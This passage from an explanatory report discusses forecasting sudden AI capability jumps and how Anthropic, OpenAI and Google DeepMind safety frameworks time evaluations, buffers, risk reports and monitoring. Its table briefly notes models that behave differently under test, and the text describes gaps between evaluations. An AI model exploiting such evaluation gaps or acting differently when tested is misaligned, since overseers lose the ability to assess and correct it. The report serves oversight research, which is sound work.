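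The method assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the evaluators, which is false of a determined attacker who adapts to each refusal. The method also applies only to a single, finished model, so it can reveal an ability the model already has but rarely shows, but it cannot predict what the next model will learn.

### Newer attempts

Howe forecast when an ability would appear in individual training runs of small models, fixing the predictions before the data existed. The study included 33 runs in which Howe had deliberately blocked the ability. These runs serve as negative cases, like lakes that did not tip, and most studies of AI forecasting have nothing comparable.

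Howe built an artificial language in which attention to the previous word is useful in itself. In ten runs where the ability was blocked from developing, its usual internal precursor developed anyway, giving a false alarm every time. A rule that combined several parts of the known mechanism gave no false alarms in 33 runs, though this is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The method works only for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand.

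Other researchers predict scores from quantities that change smoothly, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a study in which such measures made five well-known tests more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the final compute. That study aimed to choose between training datasets, which is easier than predicting when an absent ability will appear. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that future research might one day find the loss at which abilities such as strategic planning emerge.

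### How likely a precursor is

No study has compared the six routes directly. The ranking below is a judgement based on what each one leaves to measure.

| Route | Is a precursor likely? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Jump between two evaluations | Very likely | The ability grew gradually, and more frequent tests would show it |
| Last part of a many-step task | Likely | Repeated attempts and tests of single steps show progress, unless one step stays at zero |
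| Better prompting, tools or fine-tuning | Likely for known techniques only | Evaluators can try these first, but not ones that nobody has invented |
| Tests that understate ability | Uncertain | Harder tests cure saturation, but not different behaviour under test |
| Chance differences between runs | Only as a probability | Estimating it takes many runs, which are too expensive for the largest models |
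| New training method or architecture | Unlikely in public data | Existing trends describe the old method, and early trials are usually private |

### How company safety frameworks handle surprise

The first safety frameworks relied on fixed intervals and margins. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a buffer, so that a model should stay below a danger threshold even if effective compute grew sixfold before the next evaluation. In 2024 the company dropped this number, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. It also admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that buffer. At the same time, it lengthened one testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test more often but less thoroughly.

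Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has no fixed buffer, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so a model that staff begin to use just after that date might not appear in a regular report for about seven months. To close this gap, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The second rule takes effect only after somebody has noticed the increase in risk.

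The policy also has a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example of doubling, effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. Over six months, that is ninefold growth instead of threefold, so the old sixfold buffer would have been large enough at the normal speed but too small at the doubled speed.

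Such a trigger needs a reliable measure of speed, and in 2026 loss and capability indices gave conflicting evidence on whether progress had accelerated. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes a related criticism, that the company's first risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends the more flexible approach on the whole, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep.

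OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The 2025 revision covers new frontier models and significant changes to existing ones, such as allowing customers to fine-tune them, which addresses part of the elicitation problem. In August 2026 the company began to rewrite the framework after Astra neared the Critical level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which would move the check from the finished model to the training itself.

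Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its 2025 versions rely on "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold low enough that a model would cross it before it could reach a dangerous level between two rounds of tests. To choose that threshold, Google DeepMind must forecast how much a model can improve between tests, and Anthropic found it could not make the same forecast with confidence.

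Some safeguards do not depend on noticing a jump. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes keeping models in sealed-off computing environments during research and monitoring them closely once staff start to use them. Under the cost-loss rule, such measures can be worthwhile even without warning if their burden is small compared with the harm they prevent.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be matched by rules on the pace of research. If research were slower, models would change less between evaluations, however far apart the evaluations were. A slower pace would help least with a new training method, which can produce a large jump in a single model.
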